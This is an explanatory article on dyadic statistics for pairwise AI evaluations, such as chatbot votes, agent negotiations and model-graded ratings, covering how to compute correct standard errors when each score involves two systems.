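# Non-independence in pairwise AI evaluation: dyadic statistics when each score involves two systems

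## What does it mean for scores from pairs of AI systems to be non-independent?

In pairwise evaluation, each score belongs to two AI systems. A person may vote between the answers of two chatbots, two AI agents may negotiate a price, or one language model may grade another's work. A "system" here is whatever the evaluator is testing, either a bare model or a model with a fixed prompt and set of tools. Two systems evaluated together form a pair, which statisticians call a dyad, and each match, conversation, vote or rating between them is an encounter. The scores are usually non-independent, meaning that an analyst who knows one score can infer something about the error in another. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have developed methods for such data, known as dyadic statistics, mostly for studying people and countries.

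### Standard errors and independence

An average computed from a sample varies from one sample to the next. The standard error is the typical distance between these sample averages and the true average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies this idea to AI tests by treating the questions on a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set of questions. If a system answers 70 of 100 such questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 61 to 79 per cent.

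Independence enters through the division by 100. For n scores, the general formula is:

variance of the average = (sum of the n variances + sum of all covariances between different scores) / n²

A covariance measures how far two errors tend to move together, and the standard error is the square root of the whole expression. Gonzalez and Griffin (2023), in *Dyadic Data Analysis*, give the example of 20 people, each measured once. The variances and covariances of their errors form a 20 × 20 grid, with 20 variances on the diagonal and 380 covariances in the other cells. If the people are independent, all 380 covariances are zero. If the errors also have a common variance σ², the formula reduces to σ²/n and the standard error to σ/√n.

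Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 10. The average for twenty independent people then has a standard error of 10/√20, or 2.24. If the twenty are instead ten couples, and the errors of two partners have a correlation of 0.5, twenty of the 380 off-diagonal cells in the covariance matrix hold a covariance of 50. The variance of the average rises from 5 to 7.5, and the standard error rises to 2.74. At a correlation of 1, the standard error is 3.16, the same as for ten independent people, because the second partner's score adds no information. At a correlation of −0.5, it drops to 1.58, because one partner's high score tends to cancel the other's low one.

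Ordinary AI benchmarks already have this problem in a mild form, because several questions may concern the same text. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for questions that share a passage, compared with 0.44 if the questions are treated as independent. The larger figure is a clustered standard error, which includes the covariances between questions on the same passage and sets those between passages to zero. This method works because each question belongs to only one passage, so it doesn't directly apply to pairwise scores, which each belong to two systems.

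### Contests, interactions and ratings

In a contest, one system wins. One example is a vote in Battle Mode on Arena, a public website for comparing AI models. As Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains, a visitor types a prompt, reads the responses of two anonymous models and votes for one. The site then reveals their names and samples new models for the next response. Arena ranks the models with a Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of a win equal the difference between the two systems' strengths. Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes on anonymous models count towards the rankings. Because a win for one model is a loss for the other, an analyst who enters both sides of a vote records the same result twice.

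When two AI systems interact, each can receive its own score. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an experiment at the company's San Francisco office, AI agents represented both buyers and sellers in a classified marketplace for employees. The agents closed 186 deals in a week, worth just over $4,000 in total, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. A deal can suit the buyer, the seller, both or neither, so recording the outcome takes two scores. If the agents only divide a fixed gain, each extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. But some pairs of agents may find a trade that others would have missed, which raises both scores.

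The third kind is the rating, in which one system grades another. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) includes a typical instruction for a judge to score, from 0 to 10, how far an agent has achieved its social goals. The score depends on the judge as well as the agent, so a 6 from a harsh judge may reflect the same performance as an 8 from a lenient one.

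Ratings are directed scores because A's grade of B and B's grade of A are separate numbers, and the second may be missing because B never acts as judge. A's profit as a seller facing B is also directed. An undirected score, such as whether two agents reached a deal or how many messages they needed, belongs to the pair as a whole. Contest results don't fit neatly into either category because they have a direction, but reversing one only flips its sign and adds no observation.

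N systems form N(N−1)/2 pairs, or twice as many directed pairings if each assignment of roles is counted separately. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, runs every pair in both role assignments and repeats each assignment six times per scenario, with each model moving first in half of them. Four systems would produce 12 directed pairings and 72 negotiations per scenario. Repeated negotiations between the same pair are replicates, which average out the luck of single conversations but add no new systems to the data.

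In a round-robin design, every system meets every other. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports one in which five frontier models each played buyer and seller against every model, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Because these negotiations involve only five models, they shouldn't be treated as 15,000 independent observations. The amount of independent information in them depends on how the scores are correlated.

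### Two sources of dependence

One source of non-independence is the conversation itself, because both scores reflect the same topic and the same lucky or unlucky turns. In the "standard dyadic design" described in Kenny's *Dyadic Analysis* (2015), non-independence arises only within pairs, because each person is linked to exactly one other person in the sample, as in a study of 25 pairs of roommates or 54 pairs of twins. Two roommates may resemble each other (positive non-independence) or differ systematically (negative), but the analyst can treat separate pairs as independent. The usual tool for this design is the actor–partner interdependence model, which regresses each member's outcome on that member's own traits and the partner's traits.

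The other source arises because evaluators use the same system in many pairs. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2015), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, illustrate it with a change of leadership in one country, which may alter that country's relations with all the others. An analyst who treats each altered relation as independent evidence counts one event many times. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be a habit of writing long answers, which affects the votes it gets against every opponent. If the analysis uses a model with a separate strength for each chatbot, that strength absorbs the habit's average effect, and only the rest remains in the error.

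Four systems, A to D, are enough to show both sources. They form six pairs, which label the rows and columns of this grid. A letter marks the system that two pairs share, and a dash means they share none.

| | AB | AC | AD | BC | BD | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AB** | same pair | A | A | B | B | – |
| **AC** | A | same pair | A | C | – | C |
| **AD** | A | A | same pair | – | D | D |
| **BC** | B | C | – | same pair | B | C |
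| **BD** | B | – | D | B | same pair | D |
| **CD** | – | C | D | C | D | same pair |

The diagonal covers dependence within an encounter, such as between the two scores of an AB conversation, and dependence between replicates of AB. The letters off the diagonal show dependence that comes from reusing systems. Of the 15 possible combinations of two pairs, 12 share a system. The exceptions are AB with CD, AC with BD, and AD with BC. Each pair therefore overlaps with four of the other five. In a round robin of 20 systems, each of the 190 pairs overlaps with 36 of the other 189, which is a much smaller fraction but a larger number of overlaps.

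Clustering by passage, as on DROP, does not work for this grid because the clusters would overlap, with an AB score belonging to both A's cluster and B's. A dyadic-robust standard error handles this by allowing correlated errors between any two pairs that share a member and assuming zero covariance between pairs that share none, which are the dashes in the grid.

Ignoring non-independence can make standard errors much too small. Aronow and colleagues reanalysed a well-known study of armed disputes, with 39,988 yearly observations on 1,178 pairs of states drawn from 146 states. The study found that pairs with more shared memberships of international organisations fought less, with an estimated coefficient of −0.011. The standard error was 0.002 if all observations counted as independent, 0.005 after allowing for repeated observations of the same pair, and 0.008 after also allowing for pairs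 that share a state. The estimate was more than five standard errors from zero under the first assumption, but not significant at conventional levels under the last. The 0.005 figure corresponds to an AI evaluation that accounts for replicates of the same pair but ignores that a system can appear in several pairs.

Harrison and Jacho-Chávez (2026), in *Rate-Agnostic Wald Inference for Dyadic Regressions*, found a similar gap in trade data. Among 136 countries with 9,613 directed trade flows, dyadic-robust standard errors were 1.3 to 4.2 times as large as those that assume independence. Most of their conclusions held after this correction, but the evidence that an exporter's total output and an importer's matter to different degrees for trade became too weak to reject equality. The test statistic for a difference fell from 21.02 to 3.80, just under the critical value of 3.84.

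### From couples and countries to AI systems

Psychologists came to these methods by studying couples. Gonzalez and Griffin recall that researchers often collected data from only one partner, or averaged the two, to make the observations independent. Early methodological work treated dependence mainly as a threat to significance tests, while later work tried to explain one partner's influence on the other. The standard textbook, *Dyadic Data Analysis* by Kenny, Kashy and Cook (2006), has chapters on the actor–partner model and on the social relations model, which splits each score into actor, partner and pair effects plus noise. Economists met the same structure in trade between countries and in informal risk sharing. A 2007 paper on risk sharing by Marcel Fafchamps and Flore Gubert proposed an early dyadic-robust estimator. *Nonparametric Dyadic Quantile Regression* (2026) adds friendships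 between pupils and international financial flows as applications. In political science, conflict between states was a central case, and Aronow and colleagues counted 62 papers with dyadic analyses in three journals over five years. In research on AI agents, *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) cites the actor–partner and social relations models as background to its description of two-agent conversations.

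The dyadic-robust estimator's guarantees are hard to apply to AI evaluations because few include enough systems. The estimator becomes accurate as the number of units grows, and in simulations by Aronow and colleagues it was reliable with roughly 50 to 100 units. Extra replicates are easy to run, but they do not increase the number of systems. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for cluster-robust methods, and puts the false-positive rate of a nominal 5 per cent test at 8 to 12 per cent for panels of 11 to 20 models. Even for single-system tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual confidence intervals when there are fewer than a few hundred data points.

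AI systems also lack the clear boundaries of spouses or states. Aronow and colleagues exclude pairs made up of a unit and itself, but PieArena has each model negotiate 20 times with a second copy of itself. Results can be quite different between encounters with a copy (self-play) and encounters with a different system (cross-play). In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Google's Gemini-3-Pro divided the gains almost evenly with its own copy, but took 66.7 per cent of them as a buyer facing models from OpenAI and Alibaba.

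Scores may also be correlated when two pairs have no model in common. If A and C come from one developer and B and D from another, shared training data could link the AB and CD scores. *Robust Inference for Dyadic Data with Spatially Dependent Nodes* (2026) addresses the geographical version of this problem, in which flows between entirely different places are correlated because the places are neighbours. The usual dyadic correction leaves those covariances out. How similar related AI models are is an empirical question, and there is no ready-made measure of the distance between them as there is for places.

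The form of the scores can also be a problem, because Kenny's methods assume a numerical score for each member of a pair, while a vote on Arena gives only a winner. In other respects, people who evaluate AI systems have an advantage over social scientists, because they can run every pairing, swap the roles and repeat each encounter. In the trade data, only 5,532 of the 9,180 possible pairs among 136 countries had any recorded trade, and a psychologist studying married couples can't pair every husband with every wife. But AI evaluations have few systems, many of them related, so the question is which methods built for people and countries still give trustworthy answers, even when every pairing is run.

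## How does the standard model for pairs treat two scores from one encounter?

In the standard dyadic design, such as 100 negotiations between 200 different agents, the only dependence is between the two scores from each encounter. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this dependence. It is positive if the two scores tend to be more alike than scores from different encounters, and negative if they tend to be less alike.

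Kenny, Kashy and Cook give four reasons why the scores may be linked. The two members may have been similar before they met. One member's behaviour may affect the other's outcome. The members may influence each other, as when one concession leads to another. Finally, both may face the same conditions. For example, two chatbots that never interact may both get low grades because they answered the same confusing prompt.

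### Measuring the correlation

Suppose there are n encounters with two scores each. The between-pair mean square, MSB, is twice the variance of the n pair averages. The within-pair mean square, MSW, is the sum of the squared differences between partners, divided by 2n. The estimate of ρ is:

ρ = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + MSW)

To see why this works, suppose every score has variance σ² and the two scores from an encounter have correlation ρ. Their average has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2, so MSB is σ²(1 + ρ) on average. Their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), so MSW is σ²(1 − ρ) on average. MSB − MSW is therefore 2ρσ² on average, MSB + MSW is 2σ² on average, and the ratio of these two values is ρ.

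In Kenny's example of ten pairs, MSB is 6.828 and MSW is 1.750, so the estimated correlation is 5.078/8.578, or 0.592. With so few pairs, even a correlation this large is only just significant (p = 0.046). Kenny therefore advises researchers with fewer than 35 pairs to assume that the scores are dependent, because a test would often miss the dependence.

Gonzalez and Griffin also define the intraclass correlation as the variance between pairs divided by the total variance. This version is common in multilevel models, which give each encounter its own random shift, shared by both members. But a variance can't be negative, so the model can't represent two scores that move in opposite directions. Kenny warns in *A Brief Introduction to Dyadic Data Analysis* that such methods treat negatively correlated scores as independent. This is a risk with agents that bargain over a price, because a good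 price for the seller is a bad one for the buyer. The software may report a between-pair variance of zero, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that the pairing doesn't matter. A model that directly estimates the covariance of the two errors avoids the problem.

### Buyers, sellers and identical copies

The right measure also depends on whether the members are distinguishable, which means that a meaningful factor, such as being the buyer or the seller, puts them in order. Two copies of a model with the same prompt, playing a symmetrical game, are indistinguishable. If an analyst calls one of them "agent 1" because its scores come first in the file, the results would change if someone reordered the file.

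*SPSS programs for the measurement of nonindependence in standard dyadic designs* (Alferes and Kenny, 2009) uses the intraclass correlation when the members of a pair are indistinguishable. When they are distinguishable, as with sellers and buyers, the usual choice is the Pearson correlation between the sellers' scores and the buyers' scores. The Pearson correlation ignores any difference between the two roles' average scores, while the intraclass correlation counts it as dissimilarity.

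The two can differ greatly. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 within each role, the true correlation is 0.4, and sellers average 20 points more than buyers. MSB is still about 140, but the gap between the roles raises MSW from 60 to 260. The intraclass formula then gives −0.30, so the scores appear to be negatively correlated.

Kenny points out that if the members of a pair differ in some respect that doesn't affect their scores, it is better to treat them as indistinguishable. In a conversation between two AI agents, for example, the analyst can test whether speaking first gives an advantage before deciding whether to distinguish the agents by speaking order.

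### The actor–partner model

The intraclass correlation shows how strongly two scores are linked but doesn't explain either of them. The actor–partner interdependence model (APIM) adds explanatory traits. For a negotiation, the trait might be how much computation each agent may use before it replies, and the model has one equation for each role:

seller's score = c₁ + a₁ × seller's trait + p₁ × buyer's trait + e₁

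buyer's score = c₂ + a₂ × buyer's trait + p₂ × seller's trait + e₂

The coefficients a₁ and a₂ measure how an agent's own trait affects its score, and p₁ and p₂ measure how its partner's trait does. The correlation ρ between the errors e₁ and e₂ captures any association between the two scores that the traits don't explain, such as one caused by an unusually easy scenario. If the members are indistinguishable, both equations have the same constant c, the same a and p, and the same error variance. Psychologists call a the actor effect and p the partner effect, but the social relations model uses those names for a system's average influence across many partners, so "own-trait" and "partner-trait" coefficients are clearer labels here.

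In the indistinguishable case, the model splits into two ordinary regressions. Averaging the two members' equations gives the first, in which the pair's average score rises by a + p for each unit of its average trait. Subtracting one equation from the other removes everything the members share and gives the second, in which the difference in scores rises by a − p for each unit of difference in the trait. Therefore a is half the sum of the two slopes, and p is half their difference.

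Kenny highlights two special patterns. If a = p, only the pair's total computation matters, so it makes no difference which agent has the extra. If a = −p, only the difference between the agents matters, so an agent gains nothing from extra computation when its partner gets the same amount.

### How ignoring the pairing distorts the errors

Suppose n = 100 encounters produce 200 scores, with a standard deviation of σ = 10 in each role and a correlation of ρ between the two scores from an encounter. The overall mean has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/(2n), and the difference between the average seller and the average buyer has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. An analyst who ignores the pairing in effect sets ρ to zero in both formulas. The table shows the correct standard errors for several values of ρ.

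| ρ | Overall mean | Difference between roles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| −0.4 | 0.55 | 1.67 |
| −1 | 0 | 2.00 |

When the two scores in a pair have a correlation of 0.4, ignoring the pairing understates the standard error of the overall mean (0.71 instead of 0.84) and overstates that of the difference between roles (1.41 instead of 1.10). The correlation makes the mean less precise, as it did the average for the ten couples. It makes the difference more precise because buyer and seller faced the same scenario, and subtracting one score from the other removes the scenario's shared effect. If the correlation is negative, ignoring the pairing overstates the first standard error and understates the second.

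The same rule applies to experiments. If both members of a pair always get the same treatment, such as a scenario or a mediator, the comparison between treatments behaves like the overall mean. With ρ = 0.4, a test with an intended false-positive rate of 5 per cent has an actual rate of about 10 per cent. If the two members always get different treatments, the comparison behaves like the difference between roles. The false-positive rate then falls to about 1 per cent, but the test will miss real effects.

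Many traits vary both within and between pairs. If a regression on such a trait ignores the pairing, it misstates the variance of the slope by a factor of 1 + ρρₓ, where ρₓ is the trait's intraclass correlation. If the evaluator assigns the trait to each agent at random, ρₓ is close to zero and the usual standard error is about right. The usual standard error is then also about right for each APIM coefficient on its own, but not for their sum or difference.

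### When the total is fixed

Suppose two agents always divide exactly 100 points. If the seller gets 63, the buyer must get 37, so ρ is −1 and the second score adds no information. The mean is always 50 and has no error. The standard error of the difference between roles is 2.00, but an analyst who treats the 200 scores as independent will report 1.41. Keeping one score per encounter fixes this, as with wins and losses in a ranking.

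A fixed total also restricts the APIM. If the two scores must add up to 100 whatever the agents' traits, anything that raises one score lowers the other by the same amount. The own-trait coefficient a must therefore equal −p, where p is the partner-trait coefficient, and the two errors must be equal and opposite. The data then can't provide separate evidence for the two coefficients.

But a bargaining task with a fixed prize may not have a fixed total score, because negotiations can fail. Suppose that 80 per cent of encounters end in a deal, with shares that average 50 and have a standard deviation of 10, and that both agents get nothing in the rest. Among the deals, ρ is −1. Across all encounters it is +0.67, because the large gap between deal and no deal affects both agents alike. Including failed negotiations can therefore reverse the sign of the correlation, and so reverse the direction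 of the error caused by ignoring the correlation.

### One pair per member

All these formulas assume that each member belongs to only one pair. Kenny, Kashy and Cook found that 54 of 75 published studies of pairs had this design. For the 200 scores above, the covariance matrix has 39,800 off-diagonal cells, and only 200 of these can be nonzero under the model, two for each encounter. If the scores came from 20 systems with ten encounters each, another 1,800 cells would connect two scores of the same system. The standard model sets all of these to zero, so such data need a further correction for shared members.

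The experiment in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) meets the assumption. Each participant, recruited online, negotiated the sale of a web domain with one other person. In the treatment group, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then interviewed the two sides separately and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted. Both accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. The pair is the right unit for that figure because acceptance by both sides is an outcome of the pair.

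Satisfaction is different because each person gave a separate rating. On a seven-point scale, it was 0.74 points higher in the treatment group. Yang and Nyarko's main test treats the 319 respondents as independent and gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.38 to 1.11. As a check, they clustered the errors by pair (161 clusters, three with only one respondent), and the interval hardly changed, at 0.39 to 1.10.

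Since both members of a pair were in the same group, a positive correlation between their scores would have widened the interval. The interval barely changed, which suggests that the two negotiators' satisfaction was almost uncorrelated, perhaps because their conflict over price offset the shared experience of a pleasant or unpleasant conversation. The result would probably have remained significant even with a stronger correlation. At ρ = 0.4, the test statistic would have fallen from 3.98 to about 3.4, still well above the threshold of 1.96.

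Clustering by pair doesn't account for one shared participant, GPT-4.1, which served every treated pair. Any peculiarity of that model is therefore part of the measured effect. The experiment provides good evidence about GPT-4.1 in this role, but it can't show how much the benefit would vary between models.

Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, applied a similar regression to conversations between AI agents. Two copies of one model played a buyer and a seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, each prompted with a personality described by five traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism. There were 500 dialogues for GPT-4o mini and 250 each for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all older models. The regression includes the agent's five traits, its partner's five traits and the agent's role, so it has the explanatory part of the APIM.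 However, the paper doesn't describe any link between the two error terms for each dialogue.

The partner's traits help predict an agent's final score. For each extra unit of agreeableness, a Claude agent scored 2.50 points less and its partner 3.05 points more, so the pair's total did not fall. A GPT-4o mini agent scored 4.38 points less, and its partner's gain of 0.81 was not statistically significant. A regression on own traits alone would have shown that agreeable agents did worse with both models, but would have missed that the Claude agents' losses went to their partners. Part of the effect may come from the scoring, because Kwon and colleagues also made an apology worth more to agreeable agents.

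When the outcome is which agent accepted the final offer, the coefficients for the partner's traits add no information to those for the agent's own traits. A dialogue that ends in a deal has exactly one accepting side, which has the same effect as a fixed total. The published coefficients fit this pattern. For Claude agents, the coefficient for extraversion is −0.17 for the agent's own trait and +0.17 for its partner's, and the other four traits also come in matching pairs. In the study's comparison set of human dialogues, the coefficients for neuroticism are −0.26 and +0.27. Kwon and colleagues interpret these as two findings, that neurotic people are reluctant to accept and that others may try to appease them. But if one side has to accept, the second finding follows arithmetically from the first, so appeasement needs separate evidence.

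Leaving out the correlation between the two agents' errors matters most for the effect of role, since every dialogue has one buyer and one seller. The paper mentions robust standard errors for its linear regressions, but no clustering by dialogue. If the analysis of acceptance ignored the pairing, the standard error for role is too small by a factor of √2. The finding that GPT-4o mini accepts less often as a seller would then have a p-value of about 0.07 instead of the published 0.01. The personality coefficients are less affected if the two agents' profiles were drawn separately.

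Whether this study meets the one-pair assumption depends on what counts as a member. If a member is a model with a particular personality prompt, most members probably appear in only one dialogue, but if a member is the model itself, GPT-4o mini appears 1,000 times. Kwon and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each model, so any habit common to all copies of GPT-4o mini becomes part of that regression's constant and does not undermine conclusions about that model. For conclusions about language models in general, the study has three members, regardless of how many dialogues each produced.

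## How much does reusing the same systems widen the error bars?

When the same systems appear in many pairs, the precision of an average score depends mostly on the number of systems and only slightly on the number of encounters. In a round robin of 20 systems, an analyst who treats the 190 scores as independent can report a standard error less than a third of the correct one.

### Counting the overlaps

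In a round robin of N systems, A and B each meet N − 2 systems besides each other, so the pair AB shares a member with 2(N − 2) other pairs. There are N(N − 1)/2 − 1 = (N − 2)(N + 1)/2 pairs other than AB, so the fraction that overlap with it is 4/(N + 1). This is 19 per cent for 20 systems and 2 per cent for 197.

As systems are added, each pair shares a system with a smaller fraction of the other pairs but a larger number of them, reaching 390 with 197 systems. If all scores have the same variance, and any two that share a system have correlation r, the overlaps multiply the variance of the average by 1 + 2(N − 2)r, where N is the number of systems. At r = 0.01, the multiplier is 1.36 for 20 systems and 4.9 for 197. With 197 systems, a correlation too weak to see on a graph more than doubles the standard error.

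### The variance of an average

Suppose each pair has one undirected score, such as the number of messages two agents need to reach a deal. A simple model is:

y_ij = μ + a_i + a_j + e_ij

Here μ is the overall mean, a_i is the amount by which system i raises or lowers every score it takes part in, and e_ij is everything else. The a's and e's are independent, with mean zero and variances σ_a² and σ_e².

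Each system takes part in N − 1 pairs, so the sum of all scores contains (N − 1)a_i. Dividing by D leaves 2a_i/N. The N system effects together contribute N × 4σ_a²/N² to the variance of the average, and the D separate errors contribute σ_e²/D:

Var(mean) = 4σ_a²/N + σ_e²/D

With 20 systems and both variances equal to 1, the two terms are 0.2 and 0.005, and the standard error is 0.45. An analyst who ignores the overlaps would take each score's variance of 3 (1 from each system and 1 from the error), divide by 190, and get a standard error of 0.13. This is too small because each score also has a covariance of 1 with 36 others, which makes the correct variance (3 + 36)/190. The 190 scores estimate μ about as precisely as 15 independent ones would.

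Running more encounters per pair barely helps, because it shrinks only the second term. The table assumes that e is pure noise, which averages out over repeated encounters. If part of e is a lasting effect of the pairing, repetition helps even less.

| Systems | Encounters per pair | Total encounters | Correct standard error | Assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 190 | 0.453 | 0.126 |
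| 20 | 10 | 1,900 | 0.448 | 0.040 |
| 20 | 100 | 19,000 | 0.447 | 0.013 |
| 40 | 1 | 780 | 0.318 | 0.062 |
| 80 | 1 | 3,160 | 0.224 | 0.031 |

Forty systems with 780 encounters give a much more precise average than 20 systems with 19,000. Repeating encounters between the same pairs also makes it a worse mistake to assume independence. With 100 encounters per pair, the resulting standard error is too small by a factor of about 36.

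### Fixed list or population

These figures apply to claims about a population from which the 20 systems are a sample. Another 20 would have had different a's, so the a's add sampling error. If the question is only about the 20 systems tested, the a's are fixed quantities to be estimated. The average over the list then varies only because of e, and its standard error is √(1/190), or 0.07.

The figure of 0.13 is therefore too small for the population and too large for the fixed list. More encounters do help with a fixed list, where 100 per pair would reduce the standard error to 0.007.

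Readers of a chatbot leaderboard usually want to know which of the chatbots on that fixed list is better. A claim that friendly agents get better deals, or that language models divide gains fairly, is about a whole population of agents or models, including ones that weren't tested. The same data can serve both purposes, but the error bars are different.

For claims about a population, Aronow and colleagues assume that the units are a random sample. Evaluators of AI systems rarely sample at random and tend to pick models that are new, popular or cheap to run. The population standard error then shows how much results would vary between random samples of similar systems, but it doesn't include any bias from how evaluators chose the models.

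### The dyadic-robust estimator

In real data σ_a² is unknown, and the analyst often wants a regression coefficient and not just an average. The estimator proposed by Aronow and colleagues works from the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted scores. For one score per pair, it is:

V = (XᵀX)⁻¹ [ Σ_d x_d x_dᵀ e_d² + Σ_d Σ_c x_d x_cᵀ e_d e_c ] (XᵀX)⁻¹

- x_d is the column of explanatory variables for pair d, including a constant, and X stacks these for all pairs.
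- e_d is the residual for pair d.
- The first sum adds up each pair's own squared residual, which allows some pairs to have noisier scores than others.
- In the double sum, c runs over the 2(N − 2) pairs that share a member with d. It adds the products of their residuals.
- The outer factors, (XᵀX)⁻¹, convert the result to the scale of the coefficients. The standard errors are the square roots of the diagonal of V.

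For a plain average, the only explanatory variable is the constant, so the formula reduces to the bracketed sums of e_d² and e_d e_c, divided by D². Suppose A's encounters with B, C and D all take longer than predicted. The residuals for AB, AC and AD are then positive, so their products are also positive and increase the standard error.

If pairs have several encounters, the estimator also includes the products of residuals from the same pair. Aronow and colleagues show how to compute it with ordinary software. The analyst calculates a clustered variance matrix once for each of the N systems, treating all of that system's encounters as one cluster and the rest as independent, and adds up the results. The sum includes covariances between encounters of the same pair twice, once for each member, and each encounter's own squared residual N times. The analyst therefore subtracts the matrix clustered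 by pair and N − 2 times the matrix with no clustering.

The estimator doesn't require the regression to have the right shape. If the true relationship is curved, the coefficient describes the best straight-line approximation. The estimator does require errors to be uncorrelated between pairs with no common member, which follows from random sampling of units. Its large-sample guarantee also assumes that the number of encounters per pair stays fixed as the number of units grows.

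The simulation behind the guideline of 50 to 100 units used the model above, plus an effect of the difference between the two units' traits. It drew all the components from standard normal distributions and ran 500 times each for samples of 20, 50, 100 and 150 units. The dyadic-robust standard errors quickly approached the true ones as the number of units grew, while those that ignored shared members were far too small.

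In small samples, the estimated variance of an average tends to be too low because residuals measure distance from the sample's own mean, which is pulled towards the systems in the sample. With N systems, the estimate is on average (N − 2)(N − 3)/[N(N − 1)] of the true variance. This is 30 per cent for five systems, 81 per cent for 20, 92 per cent for 50 and 96 per cent for 100.

### When the usual interval is valid

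The interval of 1.96 standard errors either way also requires the estimate, divided by its standard error, to follow a normal distribution. Tabord-Meehan (2017), in *Inference with Dyadic Data*, proved that it does in large samples for two types of design. In a sparse design, no unit belongs to more than some fixed number of pairs. In a dense design, every unit belongs to at least a fixed share of the possible pairs, as in a round robin. The dense case also requires the covariances to mostly reinforce each other instead of cancelling out.

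Tabord-Meehan tested 95 per cent intervals in 10,000 simulated data sets per design. In complete round robins where each unit had its own effect on all its pairs, the intervals contained the true value 92.1 per cent of the time with 50 units and 93.6 per cent with 100. In a sparse design with 50 units and only 86 pairs, instead of 1,225, they did so 90.2 per cent of the time. The interval's reliability therefore depends mainly on the number of units, though extra pairs can make the estimate more precise.

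Unbalanced designs did worse. When a few units belonged to many pairs and most belonged to only a few, coverage was 86.1 per cent with 100 units and 89.4 per cent with 250. An AI evaluation has this shape if a few well-known models face everyone while most others have only a handful of opponents. Tabord-Meehan suggests replacing 1.96 with a larger critical value from a t distribution, whose degrees of freedom are:

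number of units × (median pairs per unit / largest number of pairs for any unit)

A full round robin of 20 systems has 20 degrees of freedom and a critical value of 2.09. If the median system has five opponents and the busiest has 19, the degrees of freedom fall to about five and the critical value rises to about 2.5. Tabord-Meehan calls this rule for setting the degrees of freedom ad hoc, and it only partly corrected the coverage of the unbalanced designs.

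Covariances that cancel out are harder to detect. In one simulation, a unit's effect raised its scores within its own group and lowered them against the other group by the same amount. When the groups were set so that positive and negative covariances nearly balanced, coverage was only 84 per cent even with 250 units. Something similar could happen if a model's habits help it cooperate with models from the same developer but hinder it with others.

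Tabord-Meehan's proof also requires all the coefficients in a regression to become more precise at the same rate. This is a problem when a regression includes both a trait of the systems, such as how much computation each may use, and a trait of the pairing, such as whether both come from the same developer. The coefficient on the system trait may become more precise mainly as the number of systems grows, and the coefficient on the pairing trait as the number of pairs grows. In September 2026, Harrison and Jacho-Chávez proved that the dyadic-robust test of several coefficients together remains valid in large samples even if the analyst doesn't know these rates.

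Their result still limits how much the rates can differ. With one score per pair in a full round robin, the ratio between the largest and smallest variances in the calculation must grow more slowly than the square root of the number of systems. The number of coefficients must also stay fixed as systems are added, which rules out models that estimate a separate strength for each system.

### Deleting or resampling whole systems

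The dyadic-robust formula can produce a negative variance in small samples, because negative products of residuals can outweigh the squared residuals. Harrison and Jacho-Chávez therefore also study a jackknife, which re-estimates the coefficient once for each system, leaving out all of that system's encounters. For G systems, the variance is (G − 1)/G times the sum of the squared deviations of these G estimates from their mean, so it can't be negative.

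In the example with 20 systems, the jackknife variance is correct on average for the system effects but counts the pair noise about twice, because deleting either of the two systems in a pair removes their score. It averages 0.211 against a true variance of 0.205, which makes the standard error 0.46 instead of 0.45. Harrison and Jacho-Chávez prove that in large samples this kind of double counting makes the test too cautious, never too lenient.

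A bootstrap can follow the same principle by resampling systems. The analyst draws 20 systems from the list at random, with replacement, and keeps the scores of all pairs among them. A system drawn twice counts double against each opponent, and the analyst drops pairings of a system with itself. The spread of the average over many draws approximates the population standard error. Resampling the 190 scores instead gives a standard error of about 0.12, because it treats scores that share a system as independent. Resampling the encounters within each pair suits a fixed list, since it keeps every system and every pairing in the data.

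### Why two-way clustering misses some overlaps

Many researchers use two-way clustering instead. When each row of data lists a first and a second system, this method allows correlation between rows that share a first system and between rows that share a second system. Tabord-Meehan notes that many papers describe the full dyadic problem and then use this method, which doesn't cover all of it.

Suppose each pair of systems from A to D is listed alphabetically. Clustering by the first-listed system links AB, AC and AD through A, and BC and BD through B. Clustering by the second-listed system links AC and BC through C, and AD, BD and CD through D. But B is second in AB and first in BC and BD, so the method treats AB as independent of both. It also treats CD as independent of AC and BC, because C is first in CD and second in the other two. The method therefore misses four of the 12 pairs of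 scores that share a system.

Two-way clustering misses a third of the overlaps for any number of systems in a fixed order. It misses an overlap when the shared system comes between its two opponents in the order, and in any group of three systems, exactly one is in the middle. In the example with 20 systems, it captures 24 of each score's 36 covariances on average. Even without estimation error, it would give a standard error of 0.38 instead of 0.45.

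Suppose every pair of systems meets in both roles, such as buyer and seller, and the data has one column for each role. Half of the overlaps between different pairs then involve a system that is in one column for the first pair and the other column for the second. If a system contributes equally to the outcome in both roles, a standard error of the average that misses these overlaps is too small by a factor of about √2.

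### The MIT negotiation competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports an evaluation with enough systems for these methods to work well. Participants wrote prompts for negotiating agents, all of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Each agent met every other in both roles, which produced 38,612 negotiations per scenario, or about 120,000 in all.

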